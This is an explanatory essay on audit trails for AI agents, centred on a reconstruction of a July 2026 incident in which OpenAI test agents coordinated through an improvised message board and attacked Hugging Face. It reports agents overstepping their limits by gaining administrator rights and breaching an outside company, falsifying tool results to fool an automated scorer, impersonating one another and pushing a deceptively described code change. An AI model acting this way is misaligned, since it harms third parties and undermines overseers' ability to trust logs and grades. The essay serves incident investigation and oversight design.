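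Some services don't accept tokens. Consumers' agents often use shopping sites whose only credential is a session cookie, the small file that keeps a person logged in. If agent-42 bought the ticket through the airline's website this way, the airline would record an ordinary customer, with no agent and no delegation chain. Sweeney (2026) raised this problem after reading the proposed charter and asked for a form of evidence that doesn't depend on OAuth. He is an engineer at a company that is developing a way to delegate credentials and would benefit from such evidence, but he is right about the gap, which probably affects most of the websites that agents use today.

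#### Three companies, three searches

An auditor would like to retrieve all the records about t-88 with one query. The proposed query interface would let her search an audit store and a transparency log by session, agent, person or time. But the interface is optional and hasn't been written yet, and the proposal doesn't describe a search across two operators' stores. She would have to query each operator separately, under its own access rules, and merge the results herself.

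If the companies had chosen different designs, this would be even harder. An airline using Agent Audit Trail would file its records under its own session ID. An agency using Agent Flight Recorder could keep its events encrypted and release a separate key for each one. The auditor would have to say which events she wanted before she could read them, and the agency could give her everything she asked for without mentioning the event that matters.

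### What the architecture doesn't solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their design leaves open. The first is that a service may refuse to record what happened at its boundary. If an agent booked a flight, the ticket and the payment would still be evidence of the booking, but if it deleted a file on somebody else's server, there might be no other evidence. The agency could refuse to deal with services that don't return signed records, although a small agency can hardly impose that on a large airline.

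They also can't prevent operators from colluding across all the roles. If the agency, the airline, the user's operator and the auditing service agreed on a false story, they could produce a consistent trail and register it on time, and an independent transparency log wouldn't expose them. The draft lets one organisation take several roles, so a travel group that owned the assistant, the agency and the audit store would need to persuade only the airline.

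The third is the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its user wants. The trail can show that agent-42 dropped the price limit, but agent-42 may do the same with the next customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the architecture for later investigations and left real-time enforcement out of scope, so the airline could record every step of this booking correctly and still sell the ticket.

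## What did the records show after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the actions of about 1,200 agents without any of these audit designs. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages through an internal server for software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

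This case was easier than the flight booking because all the agents had the same operator and OpenAI accepted that they were responsible. But nobody had planned for these agents to talk to each other, so there was no plan to record it, which made that part of the case harder.

### What each company could see

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had records of more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model had caused them.

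*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from the fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later that month. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, from 9 July to 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the logs of a code sandbox that the agents had used outside OpenAI, and matched them with its own platform logs. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach), the agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so logs from those systems alone would have missed the first two days.

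Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told the magazine that every destructive call the agents made to cloud services included a setting that only simulates the action. If Hugging Face had logged only operation names, a simulated deletion could have looked like a real one.

OpenAI held the records from the agents' side of the attack. It let three outside researchers examine them, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days at OpenAI's offices and two main sources of data: a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

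| Record | Supplied by | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox logs matched with platform logs | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | The agents' reasoning and their message board |
| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | About 1.2 million entries | Messages sent elsewhere; possible edits before OpenAI made the copy |
| Transcripts of agents' runs | OpenAI | About 1,300 | Times of single actions; lost segments; some false results |

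There are far fewer messages than the 1.2 million entries, because the agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The researchers identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that the remaining entries contained a few thousand more.

The two sides' evidence led to different conclusions about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and had found another way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way.

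Hugging Face's logs fit both explanations, since an agent would download the same private files in either case. The outside researchers' account is probably closer to the truth because they could read the agents' messages and reasoning, though written reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

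The accounts also disagree on some details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and posted them to the board, while OpenAI's account of the same morning puts the number at 14. Dubach dates the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. If both mean the same sandbox, OpenAI probably lacked records of the earlier access or couldn't confirm them. The accounts do agree on the more important events. For example, OpenAI and the outside researchers both put the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July.

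### Four days to connect two investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
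| 5 July | After the package server fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
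| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Investigators linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by matching details by hand. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

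In the flight booking example, an auditor without a shared identifier had to match records by passenger name and destination. Here, the stolen credentials linked the records. They were better evidence than a name because two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to hold the same credentials. But the match depended on OpenAI finding the credentials and on both companies being willing to compare their findings.

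According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests on 10 July as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, so its logs may have contained OpenAI's address six days before the disclosure. The address alone would not have looked suspicious, since OpenAI was a regular customer.

### Were the transcripts complete?

On their first visit, the outside researchers received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI later repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the set covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

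After this test, OpenAI invited the researchers back and this time gave them every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board. There were 1,196, some of which the researchers already had. They learned only after receiving this second set that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

They repeated the test on the new set with 100 messages from 7 to 13 July:

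| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action that sent the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the author | 1 |

From this, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts included a bit over 90% of that activity. The second figure is lower because many transcripts were missing segments. When an agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) reset, its recent history could disappear, and some transcripts ended before the agent stopped working.

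These estimates are imprecise because the sample was only 100. By the usual calculation, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The estimates get some support from the researchers' separate calculation that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they encountered the board.

The test is useful because it compares two records of the same event. But OpenAI supplied both records, and a sample of board messages would miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. The researchers found that agents also exchanged information through other parts of the package server and through outside services, though they judged this to be a small share of the total. A stronger test would also match the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs with the transcripts, because OpenAI had no control over those logs.

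### Missing times and false results

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for single actions. Agents sometimes checked the time while they worked, so the researchers used those moments as fixed points and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to be close together, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy in parts of transcripts where agents rarely checked a clock.

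Errors of a few minutes hardly affect a timeline of four days. They matter more when several agents make the same discovery on the same morning and an investigator wants to know which agent copied another. Quotations from earlier messages can help show this, as the offer number did in the flight booking.

The falsified tool calls are a more serious defect. They appeared in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these calls, the transcript showed one command, but the agent had arranged for something else to run or for a false result to come back. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, with results such as the word "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found that their search had missed some cases, and warned that skilful falsification might leave nothing to find. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers saw no sign in the agents'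 reasoning that they meant to fool human investigators.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues, who found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after the system had written it. In that case, the log accurately recorded a result that had already been altered, which a hash chain would not have exposed.

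Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator rights on the server that held it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that agents had altered much. But they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, so they could not rule it out.

### AI agents as readers of large logs

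Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for the three researchers to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand but said they often had to defer to the agents.

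Hugging Face had also used AI agents to read its logs, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. The outside researchers ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. An auditor who expects to read such logs should therefore arrange for a suitable model before an incident.

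The AI readers made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

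Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence also created a new kind of conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. With OpenAI's agreement, they could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and comparing the answers, though this would not help with mistakes that both models make.

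The AI readers' answers to simple, checkable questions, such as who wrote a message, are fairly convincing because a person can look up the action they found. Their impressions of how cooperative or deceptive the agents were deserve less trust.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI provided free model credits for the investigation but did not otherwise pay for it. But it agreed on the questions with the researchers in advance, set the date range, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than a hundred. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or the agents' later attack on its systems.

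Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it in the report. Readers can't verify this because they can't see what OpenAI removed.

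Breached.Company, a security news site, found that four accounts of the incident support each other, but the accounts are less independent than it claimed. The outside researchers worked from OpenAI's data and took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI used the researchers' findings in its report. Of the three large sets of records, only Hugging Face's came from outside OpenAI. Breached.Company also rightly corrected its early story that one agent had acted over one weekend.

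The evidence falls short of an audit trail because the researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Still, OpenAI showed them far more than most companies have shown outsiders after an incident, and they could check part of what they received with the completeness test.

### Which tools would have helped?

Nobody has repeated the incident with better records, so the judgments here are inferences from the gaps.

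**Separate credentials** would probably have saved the most work. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package server, and agents used it to run an earlier message board from May to early July. Willison's timeline shows that OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but the board that agents started on 8 July required no credential. If the server had required each agent to use its own credential, its request log could have shown which agent wrote each message, at least until agents gained administrator rights.

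Without that, the investigators had only the names agents chose for themselves. They first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents had the same difficulty. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which OpenAI run the key holder was. At least one agent apparently trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

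Credentials that expire quickly would have helped Hugging Face too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends them, along with monitoring for programs that behave unusually. The credentials that agents found in a public dataset would have been useless if they had expired within an hour of the leak.

Boundary records would have supplied the missing times and exposed some of the false results. If a transcript showed a harmless command but the package server or Hugging Face recorded an attack at the same moment, an investigator would know that the transcript was wrong. Boundary records couldn't have been used to check commands that affected only the agent's own container, because no other service received them. A recorder for those commands would have had to run outside the agents' virtual machines, because agents gained full control of some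 of these machines and might have tampered with a recorder inside.

**Independent storage** would have shown whether anyone had altered the message board. OpenAI could have sent a copy of each entry, or at least a regular hash of the whole board, to a system the agents couldn't reach. Sending transcripts there as the agents worked would also have preserved the segments lost in resets.

Trace headers would have helped very little. No developer had built the message board as a channel between agents, so nothing on it would have passed the headers along. The researchers had to reconstruct the links between agents by using AI to pick out the important messages in each transcript and match the agents that wrote them with the agents that read them.

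Delegation tokens would not have recorded the assignments on the board, for a similar reason. The agents passed on work in ordinary messages, without involving an authorisation server. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

Better records also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's responders found the earlier message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.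 That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.
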